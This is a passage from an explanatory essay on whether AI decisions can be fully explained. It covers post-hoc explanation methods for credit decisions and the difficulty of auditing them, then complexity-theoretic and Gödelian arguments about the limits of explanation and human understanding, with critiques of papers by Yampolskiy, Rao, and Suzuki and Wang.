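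Guo and co-authors (2026) put the amount of US consumer credit covered by these duties at more than $5 trillion. They argue that current explanation methods can't meet the rules for financial systems built on language models, and they call present practice "regulatory compliance theater". They object that lenders may not know the principal reasons they have to report, not that the explanations are too short. A lender using the additive loan score does know them, but one using a language model may have only the output of an unstable method like LIME.

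### Who picks the reasons

The lender can also pick, from many true explanations, the one least likely to cause it trouble. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for their legal purpose, because the company and the person it has refused often have opposing interests.

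Someone outside the company could try to detect false explanations by collecting many decisions and their explanations and checking whether they are consistent. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) proved in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that this can take a very large number of queries. If each explanation covers only a tiny region around one applicant, an auditor will rarely find two that overlap, and so will rarely find a contradiction.

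### Can a true explanation tell you nothing?

Even an honest lender can give an explanation that reveals almost nothing about its model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, found a way to test for this by measuring how much the explanation limits what the model could be, rather than the explanation's length or completeness.

The person receiving the explanation starts with a set of functions that the model might be, based on what they already know about it. They might know, for instance, that it is a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) with at most three levels. Learning the model's output for one applicant rules out every function that would give that applicant a different output. The explanation then rules out every remaining function for which it would be wrong. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative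 if it makes the set of remaining functions less flexible.

They measure flexibility with a standard tool from learning theory called Rademacher complexity. You pick some random inputs and toss a coin for each, writing down +1 or −1. Then you look for the function in the set that best matches the coin tosses, and you average its score over many repetitions:

$$R_n = \operatorname{average}\left[\ \max_{g}\ \frac{c_1\,g(x_1) + c_2\,g(x_2) + \dots + c_n\,g(x_n)}{n}\ \right]$$

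$x_1$ to $x_n$ are the inputs, $c_1$ to $c_n$ are the coin tosses, and max is the best score any function $g$ in the set can reach. If the functions' outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can match any coin tosses scores 1. A set with only one function scores 0, because a fixed function is right half the time and wrong half the time. With two inputs and only constant functions, the score is ½, because a constant can match both tosses if they are the same but scores 0 if they differ.

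An explanation can be true and still be inadequate. One that only repeats the output is perfectly faithful to the model but rules out nothing. One that rules out a few functions is also inadequate if the remaining functions could do practically anything.

Günther and colleagues applied their test to four popular methods and got much the same result each time. The explanation isn't informative if the model could be any function from a very large set.

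| Method | What it gives | Not informative if the model could be | What makes it informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How steeply the output changes as each input moves slightly | Any differentiable function | Gradients that are limited in size and change slowly, or a guarantee that the explanation is stable nearby |
| SHAP | Each input's share of the output | Any decision tree, however deep | A limit on the tree's depth |
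| Anchor | A rule that gives the same decision in, say, 95% of the cases it covers | Any decision tree, however deep | A limit on the tree's depth, or a rule with no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | One changed input with the opposite decision | Any continuous function, or any decision tree | A limit on the tree's depth, or a guarantee that no smaller change would work |

The gradient result is the easiest to see. If a function is a straight line apart from tiny, steep wiggles, its slope at one point depends on the wiggle there and doesn't reveal the slope of the line.

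SHAP's failure is more surprising, because SHAP averages over the model's behaviour on a large part of the possible inputs. But its values for one applicant depend only on the model's overall average and on inputs that share at least one exact value with that applicant, such as the same income to the penny. A deep enough tree can therefore produce the same SHAP values for that applicant and still give any outputs at any finite number of inputs that share no value with them.

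The problem affects even models that simply add up a separate contribution from each input, like the loan score. For these models, SHAP recovers each contribution exactly, measured against its average. But if the contributions can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the inputs, the explanation still isn't informative. Even with the full list of 100 contributions, the applicant would have no idea what an income £1 higher would have contributed. So adding the 98 small factors to the explanation, as Yampolskiy's standard requires, wouldn't help with this.

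It helps to know that the model is well behaved, or to get an explanation that covers a whole region of inputs. If an anchor rule has no exceptions, everyone who fits the rule gets the same decision, however complicated the model is elsewhere. A counterfactual can also cover a region if the bank guarantees that it is the smallest change that flips the decision, because every smaller change then leaves the decision the same. Günther and colleagues call these strong counterfactuals. Current software provides only weak ones, because it searches for some nearby input with a different outcome and doesn't check everything in between.

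One objection is that a local explanation is only meant to explain one decision, so it shouldn't be faulted for not describing the rest of the model. Günther and colleagues reply that the methods themselves look at other inputs to produce their explanations, and that it would be very hard to judge a method if every explanation stood alone. That seems right for regulators, who care about the whole model, but it's less convincing for a loan applicant. If the model could be any decision tree, "Without the missed payment, we would have approved your loan" counts as uninformative because it reveals the model's output for only one more input, but that input may be the only one the applicant cares about.

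The negative results also depend on the recipient knowing very little about the model. Nobody believes a bank's model could be any differentiable function, and a trained network may be much smoother than the worst case. Günther and colleagues mention image classifiers that have low curvature and are still accurate. But the recipient has to know that the model is smooth, and usually has to rely on the developer for that information. Their test also shows only whether an explanation reveals anything, not how much. If gradients can't change at all, the function is linear and one gradient determines it completely, but if they can change arbitrarily fast, the gradient is worthless. Günther and colleagues don't know where between these extremes an explanation becomes useful in practice.

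They find it hard to imagine that current local methods are suitable for auditing or for high-risk uses under the AI Act. They add that collecting more explanations wouldn't fix this, because a thousand uninformative explanations are no more informative than one.

Even a true explanation can cause difficulty when the applicant acts on it. Someone who hears that an income of £45,000 would have been enough might get a raise to £46,000 and apply again, but the explanation doesn't guarantee that £46,000 is enough too. With the additive score, the bank could easily guarantee that any change adding at least 0.29 to the total will get the loan. For a large neural network, it would have to show that the decision holds across a range of applications, most of which nobody has ever submitted.

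## Is there a mathematical proof that some decisions cannot be explained?

There are proofs that some AI systems have no complete explanation much shorter than the system itself. They all rely on the idea that a complete explanation contains enough information to rebuild what it explains, and some systems can't be rebuilt from a much shorter description. But these proofs are much stronger for whole systems than for single decisions, and most people who want an explanation are asking about a single decision.

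### The compression argument

Yampolskiy argued that a useful explanation has to be simpler than the complete model but keep all the information relevant to the decision. That makes explaining a decision a kind of lossless compression. A ZIP file, for example, takes up less space than the original document, but a computer can recover every character from it. A decision, together with the model and data behind it, can be written as one very large whole number. No compression method can shorten every number without losing information, so he concluded that some decisions have no explanation that is both shorter and complete.

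The part about numbers is certainly true, and it only takes counting to check it. A computer stores a number as a string of 0s and 1s, and there are $2^n$ strings of length $n$. Suppose you want to shorten one of them by 10 bits or more. The new string can have any length from 0 to $n-10$, so the number of strings available is

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{\,n-10} = 2^{\,n-9} - 1$$

Each short string can stand for only one original, or you wouldn't know which original to restore. So a method can shorten fewer than $2^{n-9}$ of the $2^n$ strings by 10 bits or more, or fewer than 1 in 512. For 20 bits or more, it's fewer than 1 in 524,288. ZIP files work because the documents people write are full of repetition, unlike most strings.

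The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and it is the standard measure of how far the string can be compressed. The first million digits of pi look random, but their complexity is low because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because a program can do little better than store the whole record and print it. Switching programming languages changes the complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can start with a translator for another.

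No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. If one could, you could use it to search for the first string with a complexity above a million bits and print that string. The search program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet by definition no program under a million bits can print that string. You can show that a string has low complexity by finding a short program that prints it, but if you haven't found one, you usually can't prove that none exists.

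### Trained models are not random strings

The counting argument shows that nearly all strings are incompressible. Yampolskiy's conclusion also depends on some real AI decisions being incompressible, which counting can't establish.

A trained network is a very unusual string, because training is only useful if the data contain patterns. If you trained a network on half of a table of coin tosses, it would do no better than chance on the other half, however large the network was. Real networks often do well on cases they have never seen, so they must have picked up some regularity. But a description of that regularity could be far shorter than the weights and still be too long for a person to read.

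The weights also record things that have no effect on any decision. In the invented loan network, you could swap neurons A and B, along with their connections, and every applicant would get the same result. A layer of 1,000 neurons has so many possible orders that about 8,500 bits of the file record only the order. Removing that information would shorten a file of many millions of bits only slightly, but a random string can almost never be shortened by that many bits.

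An enormous network can also have a very low Kolmogorov complexity. Some game-playing networks learn only by playing against themselves. The code that trains one might be a few thousand lines long, and anyone who ran it with the same random numbers on the same kind of hardware would get the same weights. The training code is therefore a short description of the whole network, but it wouldn't help a chess player understand why the network moved its knight. Yampolskiy himself quotes a warning from José Hernández-Orallo, who worked on formal definitions of intelligence, that Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information something contains but not how hard it is to understand.

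The biggest gap is between a model and one of its decisions. Suppose a lender asks each applicant 20 yes-or-no questions. Its model is a table with one row for each of the $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) possible combinations of answers, and the lender filled in each row by tossing a coin. Almost certainly, no complete explanation of this model is much shorter than the table, so the model is about as unexplainable as one of its size can be.

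But the lender can explain why its lookup table refused one applicant by saying "Your answers match row 812,004, and the decision in that row is no." This explanation includes everything that contributed to the decision, and anybody can understand it. The applicant would be right to be angry, but only because the lender had no good reason for the refusal. So a model can be impossible to summarise even though each of its decisions has a complete one-line explanation.

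A neural network differs from this table because a single decision can involve every weight instead of one row. Its decisions may well have no short complete explanation, but showing that would require facts about the network.

Yampolskiy considered one way around the problem, which is for an AI to make only decisions that it knows it can explain. He rejected this because such an AI wouldn't always make the best decision, which could be unsafe. That's a fair worry if the best decision sometimes has no short explanation, but this is the very thing the compression argument was supposed to prove. (He also has an argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but it concerns proofs that a decision is correct, not the length of explanations.)

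### Anything simpler than the model is wrong somewhere

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Shrisha Rao applied Kolmogorov complexity to whole models instead of strings. He treats a model as a function from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a second function that people use as a stand-in for it. The complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

His complexity gap theorem is that any explanation simpler than the model by more than a fixed number of bits must differ from it on at least one input. The proof is by contradiction. If the explanation never differed from the model, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for the explanation would also be a program for the model. The model then couldn't be more complex than the explanation, which contradicts the assumption that the explanation is simpler.

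The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of complexity. A model's complexity is the length of the shortest program that behaves exactly like it, so no shorter explanation can match its behavior exactly. This applies equally to tic-tac-toe programs and tax tables. Because the theorem compares the explanation with that shortest program, not with the model's weights, a huge network could still have a short and perfect explanation.

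The theorem also doesn't show how often the explanation is wrong. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone who has a job, except that it does the opposite in 100 scattered rows of the million-row table. Listing the exceptions takes about 1,500 bits, so the sentence "It approves everyone who has a job" is much simpler than the model. As the theorem requires, the sentence is sometimes wrong, but only for about 1 in 10,000 combinations of answers.

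Rao also claims that no system of regulation can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible error in those explanations. Regulators would have to limit what AI can do, accept non-negligible errors, or give up on people understanding the explanations. He argues that a capable enough model will be more complex than any explanation people can handle, so the explanation must contain an error, and that this error stops being negligible as models grow. The last step doesn't follow, because the bound he uses is only the smallest possible difference between two outputs. If a model gives credit scores in whole points, the bound is one point, however complex the model is. An explanation that was off by one point for one applicant would satisfy his theorem.

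### How much accuracy costs

Rao does give a figure for the size of the error in one case, a random yes-or-no function like the coin-toss table. His theorem is that, almost certainly, every explanation up to nearly the full length of the table gets at least a quarter of the rows wrong. If this were right, an explanation that listed 99% of the table would still get at least a quarter of the rows wrong.

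A simple counterexample refutes this claim. An explanation could consist of an exact copy of the first 60% of the rows plus the statement "all the others are yes." About half of the remaining 40% will be wrong, which is 20% of the table. This explanation is only slightly longer than 60% of the table, but its error is below the supposed minimum.

The proof goes wrong in its union bound, the step that adds up the chances of many unlikely events. For a table of $N$ rows, take any single explanation chosen before the coin tosses. The chance that it turns out right on more than three-quarters of the rows is at most about $2^{-0.18N}$, which is tiny. There are fewer than $2^{k+1}$ explanations of up to $k$ bits, so the chance that any of them does this well is at most

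$$2^{\,k+1} \times 2^{-0.18N}$$

This product is small as long as $k$ stays below about 18% of $N$. If $k$ is nearly as large as $N$, the product is about $2^{0.82N}$, which is far above 1 and so puts no limit on the probability. The proof therefore supports the 25% error only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length.

You can get the correct trade-off by asking what it would take to repair a faulty explanation. Suppose an explanation gets a share $\varepsilon$ of the rows wrong. Add a list of the wrong rows and you can recover the whole table. Saying which rows are wrong takes about $H(\varepsilon) \times N$ bits, where $H$ is the binary entropy:

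$$H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

Almost no coin-toss table can be described in far fewer than $N$ bits. So the explanation and the list together must take about $N$ bits, and the explanation alone must be at least $1 - H(\varepsilon)$ times as long as the table. Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression, which Rao uses elsewhere in the paper, shows that an explanation of roughly this length is also enough for large tables.

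| Rows the explanation gets wrong | Shortest possible length, as a share of the table | Length for the 1,048,576-row table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,048,576 bits |
| 1% | 92% | about 964,000 bits |
| 10% | 53% | about 557,000 bits |
| 25% | 19% | about 198,000 bits |
| 50% | 0% | 0 bits |

An explanation that is allowed to be wrong half the time needs no bits, since you can just guess. Allowing errors therefore shortens the explanation even for a completely random model, but the trade-off is poor. With 10% errors, the explanation would still need more than half a million bits.

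Real models are easier to explain than this, but it's hard to say by how much. Rao also looks at smooth models, whose output can't change faster than some fixed rate as the inputs change. You can always explain a smooth model approximately by dividing each input's range into cells and listing one output for each combination of cells. With ten cells per input, the list has 100 entries for two inputs and $10^{20}$ for 20 inputs. This is only an upper limit on how long an explanation has to be, so it doesn't show why models with many inputs are so hard to explain, as Rao takes it to. For example, a model that averages its inputs is smooth, and one line explains it exactly, however many inputs it has. The averaging model is also a counterexample to Rao's claim that short explanations of any smooth model must have at least a certain error.

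His stronger argument is that real data usually vary in far fewer ways than the number of inputs suggests. If a model takes 1,000 numbers that vary in only about ten independent ways, the length of the list grows with an exponent of about ten instead of 1,000.

Rao also argues that local explanations can be much shorter than global ones. This is true for a small enough neighbourhood. If a loan score can't change by more than 2 points for each unit of change in the input, and an error of 0.1 points is acceptable, then one number is a good enough explanation for everybody within 0.05 units of the applicant. Rao claims that the explanation stays short for larger neighbourhoods too, but in his proof he splits them into smaller regions and doesn't count the bits needed to store each region's output. Even in the valid case, the explanation amounts to "people almost identical to you get almost the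 same score", which is short and true but, like many of the explanations that Günther and colleagues tested, tells the applicant very little about the model.

### An inequality for chatbots

Suzuki and Wang proved a more ambitious result in May 2026. It covers systems that answer partly at random, as language models do, and doesn't assume any particular method of explanation. They also avoided defining what makes an explanation interpretable. People can only interpret an explanation if it is reasonably short, so proving that no short explanation exists also rules out an interpretable one.

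Take a question $x$, an answer $y$, and a completely faithful explanation $e$ of how the AI responds to that question. With everything measured in bits, they prove that

$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) \;+\; L|e| + 2\log_2(L|e|+1) \;\ge\; C(y \mid x) + c$$

- $Q(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the AI gives this answer, and $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ is the surprise. An answer with a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprise of 10. An AI that performs well gives good answers a high probability, so its surprise is low.
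- $|e|$ is the number of characters in the explanation and $L$ is the number of bits per character, which is 7 for plain English text. The logarithm is a small extra cost for marking where the explanation ends.
- $C(y \mid x)$ is the complexity of the answer, meaning the length of the shortest program that produces it when given the question.
- $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI, the question or the answer.

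So the surprise plus the length of the explanation must be at least the complexity of the answer, give or take the smaller terms. If good answers are complex and the AI is good at giving them, the explanation has to be long.

To follow the proof, suppose you want to send the answer to a friend who already has the question. You could first send the explanation, which lets your friend calculate the AI's probability for every possible answer. Then you could send the answer in a code that uses short codewords for likely answers. With a standard coding method, this second message is at most about four bits longer than the surprise. Together the two messages are a recipe for producing the answer, so they can't be shorter than the shortest possible recipe.

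For example, say an answer has a complexity of 1,000 bits and the AI gives it a probability of 1 in $2^{300}$, which is a surprise of 300 bits. A probability this small is not unusual, because there are so many ways to word a paragraph. If we leave out the constant for now, the explanation and its logarithmic term have to cover the other 700 bits, so the explanation needs about 681 bits, since $681 + 2\log_2 682 \approx 700$. At 7 bits per character, that's about 97 characters, or 17 English words.

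Seventeen words isn't much of an obstacle to human understanding. The example is fair, because the bound can never be much longer than the answer itself. A program can produce any answer by printing it verbatim, so an answer's complexity is at most its own length plus a few bits. For a 500-word answer, the bound can require an explanation of about 500 words, but no more. A yes-or-no decision is a single bit, so the bound rules out no explanation. The theorem therefore has no bearing on whether a bank can completely explain why its model refused somebody a loan.

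### From one answer to the whole system

Suzuki and Wang note that an explanation of the whole system must be at least as long as the longest explanation any single question needs, apart from a constant. This minimum is far below the 28 billion bits in their example of a small model. Even a 100,000-word book written by a chatbot in one go would contain only about 4 million bits.

Applying the inequality to many questions at once gives a stronger result. If we treat a million questions as one long question and their answers as one long answer, the surprises add up and so does the complexity, but one explanation of the whole system covers them all. For example, if an AI has learned the coin-toss table well enough to be right 90% of the time, and gives its answers a probability of 90%, its average surprise is 0.47 bits per row, so the explanation has to supply the other 0.53 bits. The table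 above gives the same 53% by the same reasoning.

For a real chatbot, you would need to know the complexity of millions of good answers, which Suzuki and Wang acknowledge nobody can calculate. They instead hypothesize that no short program produces good text. Their reason is that computers weren't good at generating text until large language models arrived. That history is reasonable evidence that such a program would be hard to find, but weaker evidence that none exists, and they accept that no calculation can confirm the hypothesis.

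Whether a complex answer needs a long explanation depends on where the complexity comes from. If an AI is asked to toss 1,000 coins and list the results, the list is complex, but its 1,000 bits of surprise account for that complexity, so "It tosses coins" can be a complete explanation. Suzuki and Wang show that if their inequality used entropy, the usual measure of randomness, instead of complexity, it would give no information about the length of the explanation. A long explanation is necessary only when the question determines the answer but no short program can compute it.

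The phone numbers of all the dentists in Leeds can't be calculated from anything simpler. An AI that reliably gives the right numbers must contain them, and so must any complete explanation of it. The same is true of historical dates, the spellings of names and the side effects of drugs. A complete explanation of a chatbot would therefore have to be very long simply because the chatbot contains so many facts. An encyclopaedia is also too long for most people to read, but it is still comprehensible because readers can look up any entry and understand it. The inequality doesn't distinguish this harmless kind of length from the worrying kind, where the reasoning behind a single answer is too long to follow.

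The constant causes another problem. In the proof, $c$ includes a term equal to minus three times the length of the fixed program that turns a completely faithful explanation into the AI's probabilities. This program can be small if explanations are in a simple formal language. If they're in ordinary English, the program has to interpret English, and the only programs that do this well are language models with billions of weights. That makes $c$ so negative that the inequality holds automatically for any answer a person could read. Measuring complexity in a programming language with knowledge of English built in would avoid this, but it would usually make the answers less complex too.

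This matters in practice, since real explanations are short largely because the listener already knows so much. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" is enough for a doctor because the sentence doesn't have to repeat years of medical training.

Suzuki and Wang also explain why they measure the complexity of individual answers rather than of the environment as a whole. They take a simple rule for how likely each output is, then move a tiny amount of probability onto one very complex output. The resulting true rule can be arbitrarily complex, but an AI that uses the simple rule still performs almost exactly as well as before. So a good AI doesn't always have to be complex when its environment is, and giving up a tiny amount of performance might be enough to get a system that people can fully explain.

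### Should governance assume that explanations are incomplete?

Suzuki and Wang conclude that in most applications the world is complex and people want both good performance and explanations they can interpret, so they have to give up complete faithfulness. They recommend explaining the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use, and designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete. Settling for a weaker model also avoids the conflict. Their extreme example is a chatbot that answers every question with "I am an AI," which can be explained perfectly but is useless.

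This is sensible advice, and it fits what European and American credit rules already require. But the theorem supports it only for systems with long and complicated outputs. If a regulator demanded a complete explanation of one yes-or-no decision, this inequality wouldn't prove the demand impossible to meet. Whether anybody could meet it depends on how the model works and what counts as complete. A list of billions of multiplications certainly counts, and nobody has shown in general that no shorter explanation would.

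Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they ignore how long programs take to run, so a one-page program that runs for a century counts as simple. Language models reuse the same weights many times, so they perform far more steps than they have weights, and a complete explanation could be short on paper but impossible for a person to work through. The theorem may therefore understate the difficulty of explaining AI.

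The theorem is also limited to completely faithful explanations. A result about incomplete explanations, such as the smallest error that a one-page explanation of a given model must have, would be more useful to a bank or a safety researcher. The entropy formula gives this minimum for coin-toss tables. For trained networks, the minimum depends on how much pattern they contain, which researchers can so far find out only by looking inside them.

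## Could an exact explanation be beyond any human's understanding?

The compression argument is about how long an explanation has to be, while Yampolskiy's arguments for incomprehensibility are about the reader's mind. Two of them treat explanations as mathematical proofs, and the other three compare people to more powerful minds and machines.

### Proofs too long to read

For Yampolskiy, the ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that the decision was correct. But some proofs are unsurveyable, meaning they are too long for anyone to read and check. The best-known example is the proof of the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 by having a computer check far more cases than a person could work through by hand.

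His chess example, a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in 12 moves, can have the same problem. Black moves 11 times before the mate, and the proof has to cover every legal move Black could make each time. If Black has only one legal move each time, there is one line to check. With two there are 2,048 lines, and with five there are about 49 million. Checking 49 million lines at a minute each would take about 93 years of nonstop work.

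Mathematical logic supports him better than his own example does. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. It follows that nobody can calculate, from the length of a provable statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. If you could, you could take the statement "this program stops" and check every proof up to that limit. If the program stops, one of them would prove it, and if none did, you would know the program runs forever. That would solve the halting problem. So even if you allow a billion pages of proof for every word of the statement, some provable statements will need more.

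An AI that called one of those statements true would be right, but no human could read a proof of it from the same axioms. So if an explanation has to be a proof of correctness, some AI decisions are incomprehensible to humans.

Justifying a decision is different from tracing how the system made it, and either can be easy when the other is hard. A program could take any whole number *n* above 2 and report whether any positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ by simply printing "no" every time. A child could understand how it decides, but proving that it is always right means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. Another program might search for weeks to find the factors of an enormous number. Tracing that search would be hopeless, but anyone with a calculator could justify the answer by multiplying the factors together.

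Most AI decisions don't have a proof of correctness of any length. Nobody can prove that the refused loan applicant would have failed to repay. The argument from long proofs mainly applies to systems that do mathematics, where it became a practical matter in 2026 with computer-checked proofs that no person can yet read. A proof checker can still confirm that those answers are right, whereas people sometimes miss errors even in proofs they can read. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it 11 years later.

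### True statements without proofs

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms that a program can list is enough to prove every true statement about whole numbers. Yampolskiy pairs each AI decision with a statement about whole numbers, and each explanation with a proof. Since some true statements have no proof, he concludes that some decisions have no explanation.

He adds that the pairing doesn't have to preserve what the decision was about, and this undermines the argument. If he pairs a loan refusal with an unprovable statement, somebody else could pair the same refusal with "2 + 2 = 4", which has a very short proof. The refusal would be unexplainable or explainable depending on whose pairing you used.

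Despite Gödel's theorem, every decision that a program actually reaches has an exact account, though it may be very long. "This program, given this application, prints *refuse*" describes a finite calculation, so you can prove it by writing the calculation out. In general, if a program stops, the standard axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove that it stops. Gödel's theorem can affect claims about infinitely many cases, such as "this system will never approve an applicant with no income, whatever the application contains". A claim like that can be true without having a proof. That limits what can be guaranteed about a system, which is part of the separate claim that AI is unverifiable.

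Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use Gödel's method more carefully. They prove that an AI system can have at most two of three properties:

- It is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- People trust it if they assume that it is accurate.
- It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

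The simplest version of the proof covers an AI that always gives some answer. It uses a program G that asks the AI whether G stops. G loops forever if the AI answers yes and stops if it answers anything else. An accurate AI can't answer yes, because doing so would make the answer false. So it answers something else, and G stops. Anyone who trusts the AI to be accurate can use this reasoning to prove that G stops, but the AI can never give that answer.

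This result is about which problems an AI can solve, and it doesn't make any decision harder to explain. The AI's "don't know" about G can be explained in one paragraph. If anything, people do better than the AI here, though Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior. Training the AI to handle G doesn't remove the limit, because somebody can write a new G for the improved system.

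### Understanding a machine as capable as yourself

Yampolskiy also cites Arthur Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem, first published in 2006. It concerns an agent, which can be a person, a group or a machine, and a piece of software that tries to answer halting problems. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, states roughly that if the agent can correctly deduce certain facts about when the software is right and wrong, then the agent can also deduce that the software lacks the agent's own ability to solve halting problems.

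The proof uses a program much like G, which he calls CheckMate. CheckMate asks the software whether CheckMate stops, then does the opposite of the answer. If the software answers, its answer is wrong. If it never answers, CheckMate waits forever, so the correct answer is that CheckMate doesn't stop. An agent who can deduce which of these happens has solved a problem that the software can't.

The theorem's contrapositive is more relevant to AI. If a system can solve every halting problem that people can solve with a proof, then people can't deduce all the required facts about that system. For example, you couldn't deduce them about an exact simulation of yourself, because it would match your ability. Giving people computers doesn't remove this limit, because Charlesworth then counts the people and their computers as a single agent and compares the system with what they can do together.

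Unlike earlier attempts to apply Gödel's theorem to the mind, this result doesn't assume that people reason perfectly. Gödel's theorem only covers consistent systems, and in a standard formal system, a single contradiction lets you prove anything. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, notes that people are far less reliable than that. In experiments where people estimated sizes, a third of the answers were wrong by roughly 30,000%. His theorem still holds if the agent makes infinitely many mistakes, as long as its deductions about this particular software are correct.

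However, the theorem is about deduction, and is less closely linked to understanding than its name suggests. (Charlesworth removed the word "understand" from the 2014 statement for clarity.) The agent has to prove, for every possible program, whether the software gets that program wrong. For example, software could go through all possible proofs in order and report the first one that settles whether a given program stops. That description is enough to understand how it works. The software will also eventually find any proof that you could find from the same axioms, so it matches you. The theorem then implies that you can't deduce everything about when it is right. The theorem therefore limits what people can prove about a capable system's correctness across all inputs, and has no bearing on whether they can follow how it reached one decision.

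To conclude that nobody can fully understand their own mind, Charlesworth needs an extra assumption, which he names Knuth's Thesis after the computer scientist Donald Knuth. The thesis is that fully understanding something requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. He takes no position on whether the thesis is true, and he says the theorem doesn't show that human-level AI is impossible. In 2019 he concluded from a later theorem that either human thought isn't computational, or people have a blind spot in comprehending it, or both. He applies this to individuals and to any finite group of people.

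### Gaps in ability

Yampolskiy's argument from ability starts with differences between people. Students who plan to study mathematical sciences average 163 on the quantitative part of the GRE, a US graduate admissions exam, while those who plan to study history average 148. Adults tell a five-year-old who asks where babies come from about a seed and an egg, and may tell a younger child about a stork. Yampolskiy thinks the gap between adults and a superintelligence may be even larger. He predicts that people can't understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. In practice, he expects the limit to be lower, partly because people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion.

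The IQ barrier is less precise than it sounds. An IQ score measures how rare someone's test result is, not how hard an idea is. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is usually 15, so a score of 250 would occur in about one person in 10²³, which no test can measure. Nobody has worked out what IQ any concept requires. Admissions exams are also timed and taken alone, so they are weak evidence of what a history student could learn in a year with a good teacher.

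Short-term memory is limited, but writing gets around much of that limit. To multiply two four-digit numbers on paper, you work out 16 small products and add them up, keeping only a few digits in your head at a time. This works because you can do each small product without thinking about the others. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called systems whose parts affect each other only a little "nearly decomposable". For example, a mechanic can understand a car's brakes without knowing anything about its radio. If every part strongly affects every other part, you can still write down all the connections, but the notes may not help you see what the parts do together. Researchers have to examine trained networks to find out how far they split into separate parts.

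Teams can also understand things that no member does. Probably nobody understands every circuit and alloy in a modern airliner. Yampolskiy's definition requires a single human to understand the whole explanation, and an airliner would fail a similar test. Airliners are safe anyway, because each part has someone who understands it. A decision could therefore be incomprehensible in his sense and be no more worrying than an airliner.

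### Minds with more states than ours

Yampolskiy also applies the pigeonhole principle. If you put ten pigeons into five holes, at least two have to share. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and other minds could have far more. If you tried to match each state of such a mind to a state of your own, some would have to share. He concludes that no human could fully understand it.

A person can understand a system by knowing its rule, without a separate thought for each of its states. A row of 1,000 switches that counts in binary has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰¹, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. To add one, you start from the right, turn off each switch that is on until you reach one that is off, and turn that one on. You can learn this rule in a minute and use it to work out what follows any state.

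The argument works better if you count rules instead of states. Suppose a brain can store at most 10¹⁵ bits. A rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of answers to 50 yes-or-no questions has about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ one-bit entries. Almost all such rules therefore contain more information than a brain can hold, so no person could know one of them in full. This is the compression argument with a brain in place of a file, and it has the same weaknesses when applied to trained networks and single decisions.

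### A person with enough paper

Yampolskiy argues that people are to a superintelligence as a weaker computing machine is to a stronger one. Computer scientists rank simple machines by which patterns they can recognise. For example, a machine with ten internal states and no other memory can't recognise every string made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, like *aaabbb*. There are eleven possible counts from zero to ten a's, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same state, and it can't tell those two apart. A machine that can also add an item to a stack for each *a* and remove one for each *b* can recognise all of these strings.

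But this ranking doesn't separate people from computers. Turing based his 1936 definition of computation on a person writing symbols in the squares of an arithmetic book. A person with enough paper and time can calculate anything a computer can. A real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking it belongs at the bottom of the ranking with the ten-state machine, though it has many more states. Yampolskiy mentions hypercomputers, hypothetical machines that could do what Turing's can't, but nobody has built one. He also accepts that a superintelligence would have finite memory and speed, so the gap he describes is a difference in how long calculations take.

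At 220 years for each pass through a small model, a person would need about 66,000 years to work out an answer that takes 300 passes. If all eight billion people on Earth divided the multiplications perfectly, they would finish in under five minutes, but none of them would know what the answer was about, let alone why the model gave it.

The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written rules to produce replies in Chinese. Searle wanted to show that running a program isn't enough for a computer to understand anything. Whether or not he was right about computers, the man can follow every rule without understanding the conversation. Similarly, a person with paper can follow an exact account of any AI decision step by step but may not understand it as a whole. The ranking of machines doesn't settle whether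 there is an account that is easier to understand.

### Are some ideas closed to people?

People who say that tools and time can close the gap assume that we can form whatever concepts we need, which some philosophers doubt. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn called a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the idea of an electron, however much they are taught, but a five-year-old who can't follow relativity theory, another of his comparisons, may only need to grow up.

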